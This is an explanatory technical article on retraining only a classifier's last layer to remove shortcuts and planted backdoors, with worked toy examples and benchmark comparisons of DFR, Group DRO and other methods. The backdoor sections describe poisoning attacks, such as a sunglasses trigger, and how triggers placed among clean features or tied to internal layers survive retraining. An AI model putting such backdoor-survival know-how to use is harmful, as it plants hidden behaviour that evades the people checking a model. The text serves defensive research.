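# Retraining only the last layer of a classifier to remove learned shortcuts and backdoors

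## What is retrained, what stays frozen, and what a new last layer can undo in principle

Last-layer retraining repairs a trained neural network classifier by fitting a new last layer on a small set of chosen examples while keeping every other layer frozen. People have used it mainly against two faults, shortcuts and backdoors. A shortcut, or spurious feature, is something that correlates with the label in the training data but doesn't determine it. *Last Layer Re-Training Is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson, 2022) mentions networks that were meant to recognise pneumonia in chest X-rays but relied on hospital-specific metal tokens in the scans. A backdoor is a rule that an attacker plants during training so that the network assigns any input carrying a chosen pattern to a class the attacker picked.

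Retraining the last layer takes little compute. After running 1.2 million images through the frozen layers, Kirichenko and colleagues could refit the last layer on them in minutes on a single graphics processor. The method depends on the assumption that the frozen layers already compute what a good classifier needs and that only the weighting in the last layer is wrong. Holstege, Wouters and colleagues (2026), in *Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes*, call last-layer repairs remarkably effective but concede that they sometimes fall short. Many of the cases in which they must fall short can be worked out from arithmetic alone.

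### Features and weights

A neural network classifier has two parts. The feature extractor, meaning all layers before the last, turns an input x into a list of numbers φ(x), the features. The last layer multiplies each feature by a weight and adds up the products:

score = w·φ(x) = w₁φ₁(x) + w₂φ₂(x) + … + w_dφ_d(x)

With two classes, a single score is enough, and its sign determines the class. With more classes, each class has its own list of weights, and the network picks the class with the highest score. Most networks also add a constant, called the bias, to each score. Papers often call a feature a neuron, after the unit that computes it. ResNet-50, a widely used image network, has 2,048 features just before its last layer, so a two-class last layer consists of 2,048 weights and a bias. The rest of the network has more than 20 million parameters.

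Standard training, called empirical risk minimisation (ERM), adjusts φ and w together to minimise the average loss over the training data. The loss measures how badly a score fits a label. For two classes, with the label y written as +1 or −1, the usual choice is the logistic loss, ln(1 + e^(−y·score)), which is close to zero when the score has the right sign and a large magnitude. Last-layer retraining holds φ fixed and minimises the loss over w alone, on a separate retraining set. This is logistic regression with the features as inputs, so it avoids the bad local minima that complicate the training of whole networks.

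The method has two versions, and the difference matters for backdoors. *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining* (Hill, LaBonte et al., 2025) defines it as reinitializing the last layer and training it again on held-out data. The backdoor literature uses the term "linear probing", which *Towards Stable Backdoor Purification through Feature Shift Tuning* (Min, Qin et al., 2023) defines as tuning w while φ stays frozen. That paper mentions reinitializing the last layer only when describing other methods, and it contrasts linear probing with full fine-tuning, which updates both φ and w. Even on the same data, a last layer trained from its old weights and one trained from new weights can reach different final weights.

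### How to measure the two faults

Research on shortcuts sorts examples into groups, each sharing a label and a value of the spurious feature. The usual example is Waterbirds, a benchmark of cut-out birds on backgrounds of land or water. The label is waterbird or landbird and the spurious feature is the background, so there are four groups. *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?* (Le, Schlötterer and Seifert, 2023) reports 1,102 waterbirds in the training data, 95% of them on water. That leaves about 55 waterbirds on land among nearly 4,800 pictures, few enough for a classifier to get all of them wrong with almost no drop in its average accuracy.

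Worst-group accuracy is a classifier's accuracy on the group where it does worst. After standard training, the network of Le and colleagues correctly classified 91.2% of the test pictures overall and 99.6% of the landbirds on land. Its worst-group accuracy was 72.9%, for waterbirds on land.

Backdoors are measured with a different pair of numbers. The attack success rate is the share of triggered inputs that the classifier puts in the attacker's class, where the trigger is the pattern that sets off the planted rule. Clean accuracy is the accuracy on inputs without a trigger. In *Fine-Pruning*, Liu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2018) rebuilt an attack on a face recognition network in which the trigger is a particular pair of sunglasses. They added the sunglasses to the faces of 180 people in the training data and labeled those pictures as one target person, so that the network would identify anyone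 wearing the sunglasses as the target. The attack success rate was 100%. Clean accuracy was 97.8%, so a customer who tried the network only on ordinary faces would have found nothing wrong with it. The poisoning rate is the share of training examples that the attacker altered. For example, altering 500 of 50,000 pictures gives a rate of 1%.

### Earlier work

Before refitting only the classifier was used against shortcuts, Kang, Xie and colleagues (2019) used it in *Decoupling Representation and Classifier for Long-Tailed Recognition* to improve accuracy on rare classes. One of their datasets, ImageNet-LT, has 1,000 classes with between 5 and 1,280 training images each. They trained a network in the normal way, froze it, restarted the classifier from random weights and fitted it for ten passes, sampling every class equally often. Accuracy on classes with fewer than 20 training images rose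 from 7.7% to 27.0%. Retraining the whole network instead gave 24.5% on those classes and lower accuracy on the common ones than refitting the classifier did. After normal training, classes with more images tended to have larger weights, which gave them a wider share of the feature space. The refit evened this out, which partly explains the improvement.

Menon, Rawat and Kumar (2021), in *Overparameterisation and Worst-Case Generalisation*, extended the idea from rare classes to rare groups. They reported that a large network's bias can be confined to its classification layer. One of their remedies was to freeze the features and refit the classifier, and they suggested using fewer examples from the dominant groups for the refit. Their other remedy kept the last layer unchanged too and adjusted the decision threshold separately for each group.

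Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2022), in *Domain-Adjusted Regression*, asked whether networks fail on unfamiliar kinds of images because of bad features or bad weighting of those features in the last layer. They froze the features after standard training, then deliberately fitted the last layer on data that included the unfamiliar kind, which a fair test would withhold. This beat the best published methods by some 10 to 15% and usually came close to training the whole network with the same data, though it fell about 5% short on a few kinds of images. Fitting the last layer in the same way on features from a network that had never trained on the task did not guarantee good results, so ordinary training must have produced the useful features. In the same year, Kirichenko and colleagues independently used last-layer retraining to reduce reliance on spurious features. They retrained on held-out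 data in which every group is equally represented and named the method deep feature reweighting (DFR).

### A shortcut with a feature of its own

The following four cases illustrate what a new last layer can and cannot do. They use invented numbers that are small enough to check by hand, and real networks are not this simple.

Suppose the extractor outputs two features. The core feature c describes the bird and is +1 for a waterbird and −1 for a landbird. The spurious feature s describes the background and is +1 for water and −1 for land. Standard training gives them weights of 1 and 2, so the score is c + 2s.

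| Group | c | s | Old score, c + 2s | Score with weights (1, 0) | Value of c + s | Value of c − s |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbird on water | +1 | +1 | +3 | +1 | +2 | 0 |
| Waterbird on land | +1 | −1 | −1 | +1 | 0 | +2 |
| Landbird on water | −1 | +1 | +1 | −1 | 0 | −2 |
| Landbird on land | −1 | −1 | −3 | −1 | −2 | 0 |

The classifier gives a waterbird on land a score of −1 and labels it a landbird, and it gives a landbird on water a score of +1 and labels it a waterbird. If 95% of pictures have a background that matches the bird, average accuracy is 95% and worst-group accuracy is zero.

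Now fit new weights (a, b) on data in which the four groups are equally large. For a picture with a matching background, label times score equals a + b; for a mismatched one it equals a − b. The average loss is therefore

½ ln(1 + e^(−(a+b))) + ½ ln(1 + e^(−(a−b)))

This expression is convex (it curves upward everywhere) and doesn't change when b is replaced by −b, so for any a it is lowest at b = 0. The retrained layer therefore gives the shortcut no weight and classifies all four groups correctly.

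This result depends on the retraining data being balanced. If 95% of the retraining pictures match, the two halves in the formula become 0.95 and 0.05, and the formula is no longer symmetric. With a mild penalty on large weights, 0.1(a² + b²), the minimum is then near a = 0.91, b = 0.69, compared with a = 1.18, b = 0 on balanced data. The unbalanced weights still classify all four groups correctly, but a mismatched picture passes the decision threshold by only 0.22, against 1.60 for a matching one, so a little noise in c is enough to misclassify it. An unbalanced refit can still be better than the old weights (1, 2), which fits the finding, reported by Hill and colleagues, that worst-group accuracy can improve even when the retraining set is an imbalanced part of the training data.

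In the toy, with c free of noise and both features the same size, a last layer fitted with a penalty on squared weights would never give s more weight than c, so it would not arrive at weights like (1, 2). This does happen in a slightly richer model used by Holstege and colleagues. Their spurious feature is five times as large as the core feature and agrees with the label in 90% of 1,000 training examples, and many other features are pure noise. The penalty favors large features. To move the score by 1, a feature of size 1 needs a weight of 1, which adds a penalty of 1, while a feature of size 5 needs a weight of 0.2, which adds only 0.04. With enough noise features, the smallest-penalty way to fit the training data is to classify the majority by the shortcut and fit the exceptions using the noise, which is useless on new data.

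Direct evidence from trained networks agrees with the toy example. *Complexity Matters* (2024) measures the ratio of the average last-layer weight on core neurons to that on spurious neurons, before and after retraining. The ratio rose markedly whether the retraining data was balanced or the original, skewed data.

### Neurons that mix the core feature with the shortcut

The case above is favorable because the extractor outputs c and s separately. Suppose instead that it has a single neuron, which computes c + s. As the table shows, this neuron outputs 0 for both groups with mismatched backgrounds, waterbirds on land and landbirds on water. A last layer will therefore give both groups identical scores, whatever its weight and bias, even though they need opposite labels. Training it on balanced data or more data doesn't change this.

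If one neuron computes c + s and a second computes c − s, a new last layer can recover the core feature c exactly by giving each a weight of ½, even though both neurons mix the two features equally. It can also recover c from neurons that compute 2c + s and c + 2s, because twice the first minus the second is 3c. Mixing prevents the last layer from isolating c only when no weighted sum of the neurons cancels s and keeps c.

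Some cases fall in between. For example, two neurons might compute c + s and c + 0.9s. Weights of −9 and 10 cancel s and recover c, but they also magnify any independent noise in the neurons about thirteenfold, and a penalty on large weights strongly discourages them. A refit on limited data will therefore probably leave some of the shortcut in place.

How much of each feature goes into the mixture depends on the original training. Ye, Zou and Zhang (2022), in *Freeze then Train*, analyse this in a two-layer linear network that predicts a number. They distinguish two kinds of noise: core noise, which is randomness in the label once the core feature is known, and spurious noise, which is randomness in the shortcut once the label is known. With standard deviations η_core and η_spu, the best fit to the training data gives the core feature a share of

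α = η_spu² / (η_core² + η_spu²)

and the shortcut the remainder. If the core noise is twice the spurious noise, α is one fifth. Now let the network have only one learned feature with this mixture, a case that Ye and colleagues draw as a diagram. A new last layer can lengthen or shorten it and nothing else. Bringing the core part up from 1/5 to full strength means multiplying by five, which lifts the shortcut from 4/5 to 4, and in new surroundings the shortcut is nothing but noise. The refit has to compromise between the two errors.

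Their theorems show that when the core noise is smaller than the spurious noise, the error after retraining approaches at most (1 + η_core²/η_spu²) times the best achievable error, which is never more than double. When the core noise is larger, they give a lower bound on the error that can grow with the same ratio, so retraining can end far from the best achievable error. The proofs assume unlimited data and infinitely small training steps, so the exact factors should not be assumed to hold for image networks. Comparing the noise levels is still useful, because a shortcut that predicts the training labels more reliably than the core feature does will crowd the core feature out of φ, and no refit of w can recover it at full quality.

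On Waterbirds, a last layer seems largely able to separate the bird and background information mixed together in a real network's features. In *Identifying and Disentangling Spurious Features in Pretrained Image Representations*, Darbinyan, Harutyunyan and colleagues (2023) used the skewed Waterbirds training set to fit a linear classifier to the frozen features of a ResNet-50 trained on general photographs. Its worst-group accuracy was 60.2%. Keeping only the 100 neurons that responded least to the background relative to the bird raised this to 67.7%, so removing individual neurons evidently does not get rid of the shortcut. They then used group labels to train a linear transformation that sorts the features into a part for the bird, a part for the background and a remainder. A classifier on the bird part alone reached 78.7%, and 81.7% after they reduced that part to its 20 main directions.

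A linear transformation followed by a linear classifier is still a linear classifier on the original features. An ordinary last layer could therefore have used weights that perform this well, but fitting it on skewed data had not found them. For comparison, Darbinyan and colleagues also fitted linear classifiers on data with equal numbers of land and water backgrounds, and these averaged 82.9%. In other networks, the mixed features may be harder to separate. Le and colleagues found neurons in a network for skin photographs that responded to the lesion when it was alone and to a coloured patch when one was present. Some of these neurons kept substantial weight after the repair.

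### A trigger that clean data never switch on

In a backdoor example, suppose a positive score means the attacker's class and a negative score means some other class. The extractor outputs a core feature c, which is +1 for real members of the attacker's class and −1 for the others, and a trigger feature t, which is 1 if the trigger, here a pair of sunglasses, is in the picture and 0 otherwise. The poisoned network's last layer has weight 1 on c and 5 on t. It correctly gives an ordinary picture of the other class a score of −1. Adding the sunglasses raises the score to −1 + 5 = 4, so the network assigns the picture to the attacker's class.

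The defender usually has only clean data. For each example, gradient descent, the standard way of fitting, changes a weight in proportion to the slope of the loss with respect to the score, multiplied by the value of that weight's feature. In clean data t is always 0, so the weight of 5 stays at 5 regardless of the learning rate, the number of steps or the amount of clean data. Liu and colleagues made this argument about fine-tuning in general in 2018, pointing out that neurons that lie dormant on clean inputs receive no update.

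Retraining can eventually stop the attack even though the trigger's weight remains. Without a penalty, training keeps raising the weight on c, and once that weight passes 5, a triggered picture of the other class scores below zero again. This is slow because the slope of the loss shrinks as the fit improves. Raising the weight from 1 to 5 takes about 150 full passes at a learning rate of 1 and about 15,000 at a rate of 0.01.

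Reinitializing the last layer is a much faster fix. If the new weight on t starts at zero, it stays there because it gets no gradient, which is also why the old weight persisted. If the new layer starts with small random weights, the weight on t keeps its initial value, say 0.02, and the trigger moves the score by 0.02.

A penalty on the weights also removes the backdoor if training runs long enough. With a penalty of τw² for each weight w and a learning rate η, every step multiplies a weight that gets no gradient from the data by 1 − 2ητ. For η = 0.1 and τ = 0.01, that factor is 0.998. After 100 steps the weight of 5 is still about 4.1, so a short run would leave the backdoor practically intact. After 1,000 steps it is below 0.7, too small to outweigh the −1 from the core feature. A solver that directly finds the minimum of the penalised loss sets the weight to zero.

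The argument also holds when no single feature corresponds to the trigger. Holstege and colleagues split the weights into a part within the span of the training features, meaning all directions that can be built by adding multiples of the training examples, and a part at right angles to it. The second part makes the weights larger without changing any score on the training data, so the smallest weights that separate the data contain none of it. The same is true of any fit with a penalty on squared weights. Plain gradient descent, however, never changes that part, because each step is a sum of multiples of training examples, so a fine-tuned layer keeps whatever the old layer had in those directions.

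In practice, trigger neurons are rarely completely inactive on clean inputs. When Liu and colleagues fine-tuned whole networks on clean data, the sunglasses backdoor disappeared completely, but the success rate of a separate attack on traffic signs fell only from 99% to 92%. They also built backdoored networks in which triggered and clean inputs activate the same neurons. In such a network, the gradient is no longer zero, and reinitializing the last layer no longer guarantees that retraining it will remove the backdoor.

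### A trigger that lands among clean examples

The extreme version of that attack leaves no trigger feature. The frozen layers turn a picture with the trigger into features that a clean member of the target class could have had. If those features exactly match those of a clean example from that class, any last layer that classifies the clean example correctly also assigns the triggered picture to the target class.

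A triggered picture can defeat a new last layer even if its features don't exactly match those of a clean example. Suppose the target class has clean examples with features (1, 3) and (3, 1), and the trigger moves a picture from another class to (2, 2), halfway between them. A linear layer gives the halfway point the average of the two clean examples' scores, so if both score above zero, the triggered picture does too. With many classes, the same argument applies to the difference between the target's score and each other class's score. It also applies to any weighted average of correctly classified clean examples from the target class. Restarting the layer, penalising it or giving it more clean data makes no difference unless the layer misclassifies some of those clean examples.

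If the triggered picture lands close to such a point but not on it, perhaps at a distance of 0.1, then some last layer can separate the two. Its weights must be large enough to turn a step of 0.1 into a change of sign. Nothing in a clean retraining set favours such weights over others, so a defender would find them only by luck.

Min and colleagues report this kind of tangling when the attacker has poisoned only a small share of the training data. Their evidence is two-dimensional maps of the features, which can show that triggered and clean examples lie close together but not whether a last layer could separate them. Attackers can also try to produce this effect deliberately. *Backdoor Attacks and Countermeasures on Deep Learning* (2020) describes a backdoor tied to an internal layer, such as the 14th of 16. Its success rate drops to almost zero only if the user also tunes earlier layers,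 for instance from the 10th onward.

### Equal features, equal scores

If φ(x) = φ(x′), then w·φ(x) = w·φ(x′) for every w, so a new last layer must give both inputs the same score, whatever the retraining set, penalty or learning rate. This limit applies to the single neuron c + s and to any trigger that reproduces a clean example's features exactly. A last layer with curved boundaries or several layers of its own would have the same limit, because the features no longer contain the information that distinguishes the two inputs. The picture at (2, 2) is a milder problem because the features do differ there, and a curved boundary could in principle isolate that point if triggered examples were available to fit it.

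Retraining the last layer changes how much the classifier relies on a shortcut, but the frozen layers still encode it. After the refit on balanced data, the toy classifier has weights (1, 0) and perfect worst-group accuracy, but the extractor still computes s for every picture. In real networks, Darbinyan and colleagues found that one linear layer could predict the bird well, and another the background, from the same frozen features.

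That matters to anyone who reuses the extractor, though it may not matter to someone who only wants better predictions from this one classifier. If another last layer is fitted with the same penalty on data in which 95% of the backgrounds match, the weights go back to 0.91 on the bird and 0.69 on the background. A backdoor can return in the same way. Because t still jumps from 0 to 1 whenever the sunglasses appear, a few poisoned pictures in a later retraining set would be enough to give t a weight again.

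## Bird photographs with misleading backgrounds, and the other standard benchmarks

The invented examples don't show whether a real network that misjudges waterbirds on land still computes a usable bird feature. Kirichenko and colleagues tested this in 2022 on Waterbirds, a dataset Sagawa and colleagues built in 2019. Its training set has 3,498 landbirds on land, 184 landbirds on water, 1,057 waterbirds on water and 56 waterbirds on land, so about 95% of the birds in each class have a matching background. (The 2022 paper lists the sizes in a different order from the groups, so matching the two lists in order gives the wrong sizes.)

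### The bird without its background

Kirichenko and colleagues trained several ResNet-50 networks, starting from weights pretrained on ImageNet, a large collection of general photographs. The networks differed in how often the background matched the bird during training, and one was trained only on birds on plain grey. Each network was then tested on ordinary pictures and on the same birds on plain grey.

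| Training pictures | Worst-group accuracy, ordinary pictures | Worst-group accuracy, birds on grey |
|---|---|---|
| Background matches in 50% | 91.9% | 94.7% |
| Background matches in 95% | 73.8% | 93.7% |
| Background matches in 100% | 38.4% | 94.0% |
| Birds on grey only | 75.2% | 95.5% |

The third network was trained without any mismatched pictures and misclassified most pictures in its worst group. On grey backgrounds, the same network, with the same last layer, did about as well as the network trained on balanced backgrounds. Every grey picture has the same background, so the network can only have used the bird to tell the classes apart. The test also worked with the background as the label and the bird as the shortcut. A network trained on 95% matching pictures had a worst-group accuracy of 77.4% on ordinary pictures and 93.1% on backgrounds without birds.

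The network in the last row of the table was trained on pictures with grey backgrounds, so it had no background shortcut to learn, yet it reached only 75.2% on ordinary pictures. Unfamiliar backgrounds can evidently disrupt a classifier even when its training data has no spurious correlation.

To see why removing the background helped so much, Kirichenko and colleagues compared the class scores, also called logits, for three versions of each test picture. They found that

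score(bird on background) ≈ score(bird alone) + score

and named this logit additivity. If a waterbird adds 1 to the waterbird score and a land background subtracts 2, the total is −1 and the network answers "landbird". Without the background, the score is +1 and the answer is right. The background pushes the score by roughly the same amount whichever bird stands in front of it.

This is encouraging, but neither the grey pictures nor the additive scores prove that a new last layer can fix the network. The single neuron from the earlier example, which computes c + s, would pass both tests, because its output is the sum of a bird part and a background part and equals c when the background is removed, yet no last layer could repair it. The only way to find out whether the bird and the background are separable in the features is to refit the last layer.

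### The recipe

Deep feature reweighting, DFR, has six steps:

1. Train the whole network in the standard way on the skewed training set. This step needs no group labels.
2. Run held-out examples through the frozen network and save their features.
3. Standardise each feature by subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation, both computed on the retraining data.
4. Keep every example from the smallest group and draw the same number at random from each of the other groups. On Waterbirds this leaves about 500 pictures.
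5. Throw away the old last layer and fit a new one from scratch by logistic regression with an L1 penalty, which is proportional to the sum of the absolute values of the weights.
6. Repeat steps 4 and 5 ten times with new random draws and average the ten sets of weights.

With 2,048 weights and 500 pictures, many different last layers fit the retraining data perfectly. The L1 penalty favours those that use few features, because it sets many weights to exactly zero. In the main version, Kirichenko and colleagues tuned only the strength of this penalty. They fitted the layer on half of the held-out data, chose the strength that gave the best worst-group accuracy on the other half, and then refitted the layer on all the held-out data.

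Standardising puts all neurons on the same scale, which counters the penalty's bias towards large features, but it doesn't remove the correlations between neurons. Holstege and colleagues report that whitening, which also removes these correlations, can improve DFR.

Averaging linear layers fitted to different draws of the data uses examples that any single draw would leave out. It doesn't make the classifier larger, because the average of ten linear layers is also a linear layer. On CelebA, a benchmark of celebrity portraits, one fit gave a worst-group accuracy of about 85%, and the average of three gave 88.6%.

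Instead of discarding most of the larger groups, one can keep all the data and sample the groups equally often during training. Kirichenko and colleagues tried this on the same held-out data and got 89.2% on Waterbirds and 67.7% on CelebA, against 92.9% and 88.3% for DFR. The held-out part of CelebA is as imbalanced as its training set, so equal sampling repeatedly shows the layer the same few rare examples. Some of the gap may also come from the fitting procedure, since the sampling versions used ten passes of gradient descent instead of DFR's procedure.

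### Results on four benchmarks

Besides Waterbirds, the main experiments covered one more image benchmark and two text benchmarks:

- **CelebA.** The task is to tell whether the person in a portrait has blond hair, and the shortcut is gender. Blond women make up 14% of the training data and blond men 1%.
- **MultiNLI.** The task is to decide whether one sentence contradicts another, follows from it or does neither. Negation words such as "never" go with contradiction. Of roughly 206,000 training pairs, only 1,521 combine a negation word with a second sentence that follows from the first.
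- **CivilComments.** The task is to recognise toxic online comments, and the shortcut is the mention of a group of people, such as women or Muslims. Such mentions occur in 58% of the toxic training comments and 38% of the others. There are eight attributes and two labels, hence 16 groups, and they overlap because one comment can mention several kinds of people.

Kirichenko and colleagues used ResNet-50 for the image tasks and BERT, a language network already trained on books and Wikipedia, for the text tasks. They compared DFR with Sagawa and colleagues' group distributionally robust optimisation (Group DRO), the leading method at the time. Group DRO trains the whole network to minimise the highest average loss among the groups. In practice, it gives each group a weight and raises the weights of groups with high losses. It therefore needs a group label for every training example, whereas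 DFR needs group labels only for the held-out data.

| Benchmark | Standard training, worst / mean | DFR, worst / mean | Group DRO, worst / mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 74.9% / 98.1% | 92.9% / 94.2% | 91.4% / 93.5% |
| CelebA | 46.9% / 95.3% | 88.3% / 91.3% | 88.9% / 92.9% |
| MultiNLI | 65.9% / 82.8% | 74.7% / 82.1% | 77.7% / 81.4% |
| CivilComments | 55.6% / 92.1% | 70.1% / 87.2% | 69.9% / 88.9% |

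On Waterbirds, a new last layer can separate the bird from the background well enough to classify at least 92.9% of every group correctly. The largest gain, 41 points, is on CelebA. The smallest is on MultiNLI, where DFR stays three points behind Group DRO.

DFR also worked when standard training had gone badly. With ten times the usual weight decay, a penalty on all the network's weights during training, the original network had a worst-group accuracy of 24.1% on Waterbirds. A new last layer raised it to 88.0%. Across eight training set-ups, worst-group accuracy ranged from 24.1% to 76.5% before the repair and from 88.0% to 93.1% after it. A poor worst-group score before the repair is therefore a poor guide to the quality of the features.

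The comparison with Group DRO is slightly uneven because DFR fits its last layer on the held-out data, while Group DRO uses that data only to choose settings. When Kirichenko and colleagues refit the last layer on a balanced subset of the training data instead, worst-group accuracy was 90.2% on Waterbirds, 80.7% on CelebA, 71.5% on MultiNLI and 58.0% on CivilComments. Group DRO scored higher on all four, by about 12 points on CivilComments. Spread Spurious Attribute is a fairer comparison for the main version of DFR because it also trains on the group-labelled held-out data, which it uses to guess group labels for the training set. It scored higher than DFR on CelebA and MultiNLI and lower on Waterbirds and CivilComments, with differences of at most four points.

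Reusing training examples is worse because the feature extractor has already fitted them. It trained on the 56 waterbirds on land many times, and in a two-dimensional map their features lie apart from those of new waterbirds on land. A last layer fitted to the old features is therefore tested on unfamiliar ones. Kirichenko and colleagues checked this explanation by withholding the rare groups from the extractor and using them only for the last layer. Refitting the last layer raised worst-group accuracy from 31.9% to 89.9% on Waterbirds and from 21.7% to 89.0% on CelebA. The CelebA result equals Group DRO's and uses no more data than Group DRO does, so it's a stronger argument for last-layer retraining than the headline comparison.

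### The cost in average accuracy

DFR lowered mean accuracy on all four benchmarks, by between 0.7 and 4.9 points. This mean weights each group by its share of the training data, so it estimates the classifier's accuracy on future examples that resemble the training set. On Waterbirds, mean accuracy fell from 98.1% to 94.2%, which tripled the number of mistakes from about 2 in 100 pictures to about 6.

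Some loss of mean accuracy is expected, because a background that matches the bird 95% of the time helps identify a blurred or half-hidden bird, and a classifier that ignores the background can't use that evidence. Group DRO has similar losses, so freezing the features is not the main cause. The refit on training data lost less on Waterbirds, with a mean accuracy of 97.0% and a worst-group accuracy of 90.2%. The loss on CelebA is uncertain, because a second table in the same paper lists DFR's mean accuracy there as 89.6% instead of 91.3%.

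Whether the tradeoff is worthwhile depends on the pictures the classifier will be used on. For any mix of the groups, overall accuracy is at least as high as worst-group accuracy. If the proportions of the four Waterbirds groups changed, the repaired classifier should still be right at least 92.9% of the time, while the original could fall to 74.9%. The original is better for someone who is sure that the proportions won't change and who cares equally about every mistake.

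### Retraining more than the last layer

If the old features are adequate, retraining more layers should help little. Kirichenko and colleagues tested this by resetting different parts of the network to random weights and training them on the balanced held-out data.

| Layers retrained | Waterbirds, worst group | CelebA, worst group |
|---|---|---|
| Last layer | 93.1% | 88.3% |
| Last two layers | 93.1% | 87.2% |
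| Last block of layers | 90.7% | 83.0% |
| All layers | 35.6% | 77.8% |

The first two rows are nearly equal, and results get worse from there. The bottom row is a weak comparison, since a network this large has little chance of learning to recognise birds from 500 pictures. A better test trained the whole network, starting from its ImageNet weights, on only the balanced held-out data. The network reached 89.3% on Waterbirds and 84.4% on CelebA, about four points below DFR on both, but it was not trained on the large skewed training set. These experiments leave out the most natural competitor, which is to train a network on the skewed data and then continue training all its layers on the balanced data.

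### Comparisons from 2025 and 2026

According to Kirichenko and colleagues, when the shortcut was unknown, DFR had the best average performance of a wide range of methods in a 2023 benchmark by Yang and colleagues. More recent comparisons are harder to interpret, partly because the results for Group DRO vary widely.

*VB-Mitigator* (Sarridis, Koutlis and colleagues, 2025) tests 12 correction methods in one software framework, including Group DRO but not DFR. On Waterbirds, Group DRO's worst-group accuracy was 66.4%, compared with 91.4% in the 2022 comparison, although both used a ResNet-50. The low score is probably due to the weight decay of 0.0001. Group DRO needs strong weight decay because a large network can otherwise bring the rare groups' training loss to zero by memorising their examples. Seven of the other 11 methods scored above DFR's published 92.9%, with the best at 95.9%, but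 this doesn't show that they are better corrections than DFR. The results table has no row for standard training, so the effect of each correction can't be separated from that of the training set-up.

Papers that propose new methods also give limited evidence about the ranking. *Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise* (2026) compares its method with the version of DFR that reuses training data, which was the weaker version on all four benchmarks in 2022. *Discovering Latent Groups for Robust Classification* (2026) takes all its Group DRO figures from earlier papers, so they don't confirm the earlier results.

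The most informative rerun is *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (Delzer and Bender, 2026), which tested how corrections perform when data are scarce, as they often are in medicine. For all but one dataset, the training set had 800 images, with eight in each rare group, and the validation set had two per rare group. The networks were small ResNet-18s trained from random weights. Starting from random weights could by itself hurt DFR, which reached only 53.9% on Waterbirds in 2022 without ImageNet training.

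Their five datasets have these tasks and shortcuts:

- **Squares:** the brightness of a small square, with the brightness of the background as the shortcut.
- **Smiling:** smiles in CelebA portraits, with the opacity of an added watermark as the shortcut.
- **Blond:** blond hair in CelebA portraits, with gender as the shortcut.
- **Camelyon17:** cancer in tissue images, with the colour cast of the hospital as the shortcut.
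- **Follicles:** the maturity of ovarian follicles, with their size as the shortcut.

Four of the datasets come in two versions. In the symmetric version, the shortcut agrees with the label in 98% of images in both classes. In the asymmetric version, it agrees in 98% of images in one class and half of the images in the other.

Delzer and Bender compared DFR and Group DRO with three corrections based on methods for explaining a network's decisions. P-ClArC finds the direction in a layer's activations that corresponds to the shortcut and removes it. RR-ClArC trains the network further with a penalty on its sensitivity to that direction. Counterfactual knowledge distillation (CFKD) uses an image generator to alter pictures until the classifier's prediction changes. A teacher checks whether the true class has changed too. If it hasn't, for example because only a watermark became bolder, CFKD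 adds the altered picture to the training data under its original label.

These are the worst-group accuracies, in per cent, when the methods that need group labels had the correct ones:

| Dataset | Before | CFKD | RR-ClArC | Group DRO | P-ClArC | DFR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squares, symmetric | 1.8 | 88.3 | 53.6 | 50.3 | 37.3 | 4.8 |
| Squares, asymmetric | 12.0 | 78.0 | 81.0 | 58.8 | 63.0 | 50.0 |
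| Smiling, symmetric | 7.3 | 51.2 | 32.6 | 4.8 | 27.6 | 34.1 |
| Smiling, asymmetric | 1.0 | 84.4 | 65.4 | 42.7 | 14.3 | 1.5 |
| Blond, symmetric | 38.2 | 52.1 | 55.8 | 39.4 | 38.8 | 35.8 |
| Blond, asymmetric | 40.6 | 67.9 | 66.1 | 43.0 | 55.8 | 41.8 |
| Camelyon17, symmetric | 9.2 | 45.9 | 68.7 | 53.9 | 62.6 | 23.0 |
| Camelyon17, asymmetric | 42.1 | 36.2 | 54.9 | 75.6 | 65.3 | 60.5 |
| Follicles | 48.1 | 66.7 | 66.7 | 66.7 | 66.7 | 70.8 |
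| Average | 22.3 | 63.4 | 60.5 | 48.4 | 47.9 | 35.8 |

DFR comes last on average, although it roughly tied with Group DRO in 2022. On Blond, which has the same task and shortcut as the original CelebA experiment, DFR made almost no difference, compared with a gain of 41 points in the original. Individual results are noisy because Delzer and Bender chose the final version of most corrected networks by average group accuracy on tiny validation sets. When a rare group has only two pictures, its measured accuracy can only be 0, 50 or 100%.

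The study did not, however, follow the 2022 recipe. Delzer and Bender gave all methods the same data, so DFR had to reuse training images, 32 on every dataset except Follicles. They also continued training the existing last layer without a penalty, whereas the recipe trains a new one from scratch with an L1 penalty. In most cases the network already classified all 32 images correctly, so the loss was close to zero, the gradients were tiny, and the old weights hardly changed. A new last layer would have started without the old one's reliance on the shortcut, but it would still have had to learn from memorised images. Delzer and Bender acknowledge that held-out data would probably have helped DFR.

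The Follicles results support this explanation. DFR used 372 images, 93 from each group, and the network initially classified only 81.6% of them correctly. DFR had the highest worst-group accuracy of all the methods, but its lead amounts to at most a few of the about 150 test images.

Delzer and Bender also suggest that changing the last layer may not be enough for simple shortcuts, such as background brightness. Their own results for CFKD count against this. In their implementation, CFKD also trained only the last layer of the same biased network, yet it reached 88.3% on the symmetric Squares data, against 4.8% for DFR. The frozen features were evidently good enough, and DFR lacked suitable data. CFKD had a large advantage in data because it generated four altered pictures for every training and validation image, and its teacher, standing in for a human expert, was a network trained on balanced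 data.

The 2022 ranking therefore does not apply to a few dozen memorised images. Neither study overturns it for a pretrained network and several hundred held-out examples, because Sarridis and colleagues left out DFR and Delzer and Bender did not include Waterbirds.

Even with enough data, DFR still needs someone to supply the group labels. Hill and colleagues call it an "idealized" form of last-layer retraining partly for this reason. Delzer and Bender tried to obtain the labels by clustering heatmaps of the image regions behind each decision. The clusters were too poor to use in four of their nine settings. In the other five, DFR's average accuracy over the groups was lower than with the correct labels in four settings and the same in one. On Follicles it fell from 82.7% to 76.1%, losing almost two thirds of DFR's improvement.

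## Stronger shortcuts and weaker features: digits, textures and training from scratch

Last-layer retraining had two advantages on Waterbirds. About one training picture in twenty had a mismatched background, so recognising the bird helped lower the training loss. The network also started from ImageNet weights, so it could already tell many animals apart. Without these advantages, retraining works less well, and in some cases the new last layer does little better than guessing.

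### An easy digit above a harder picture

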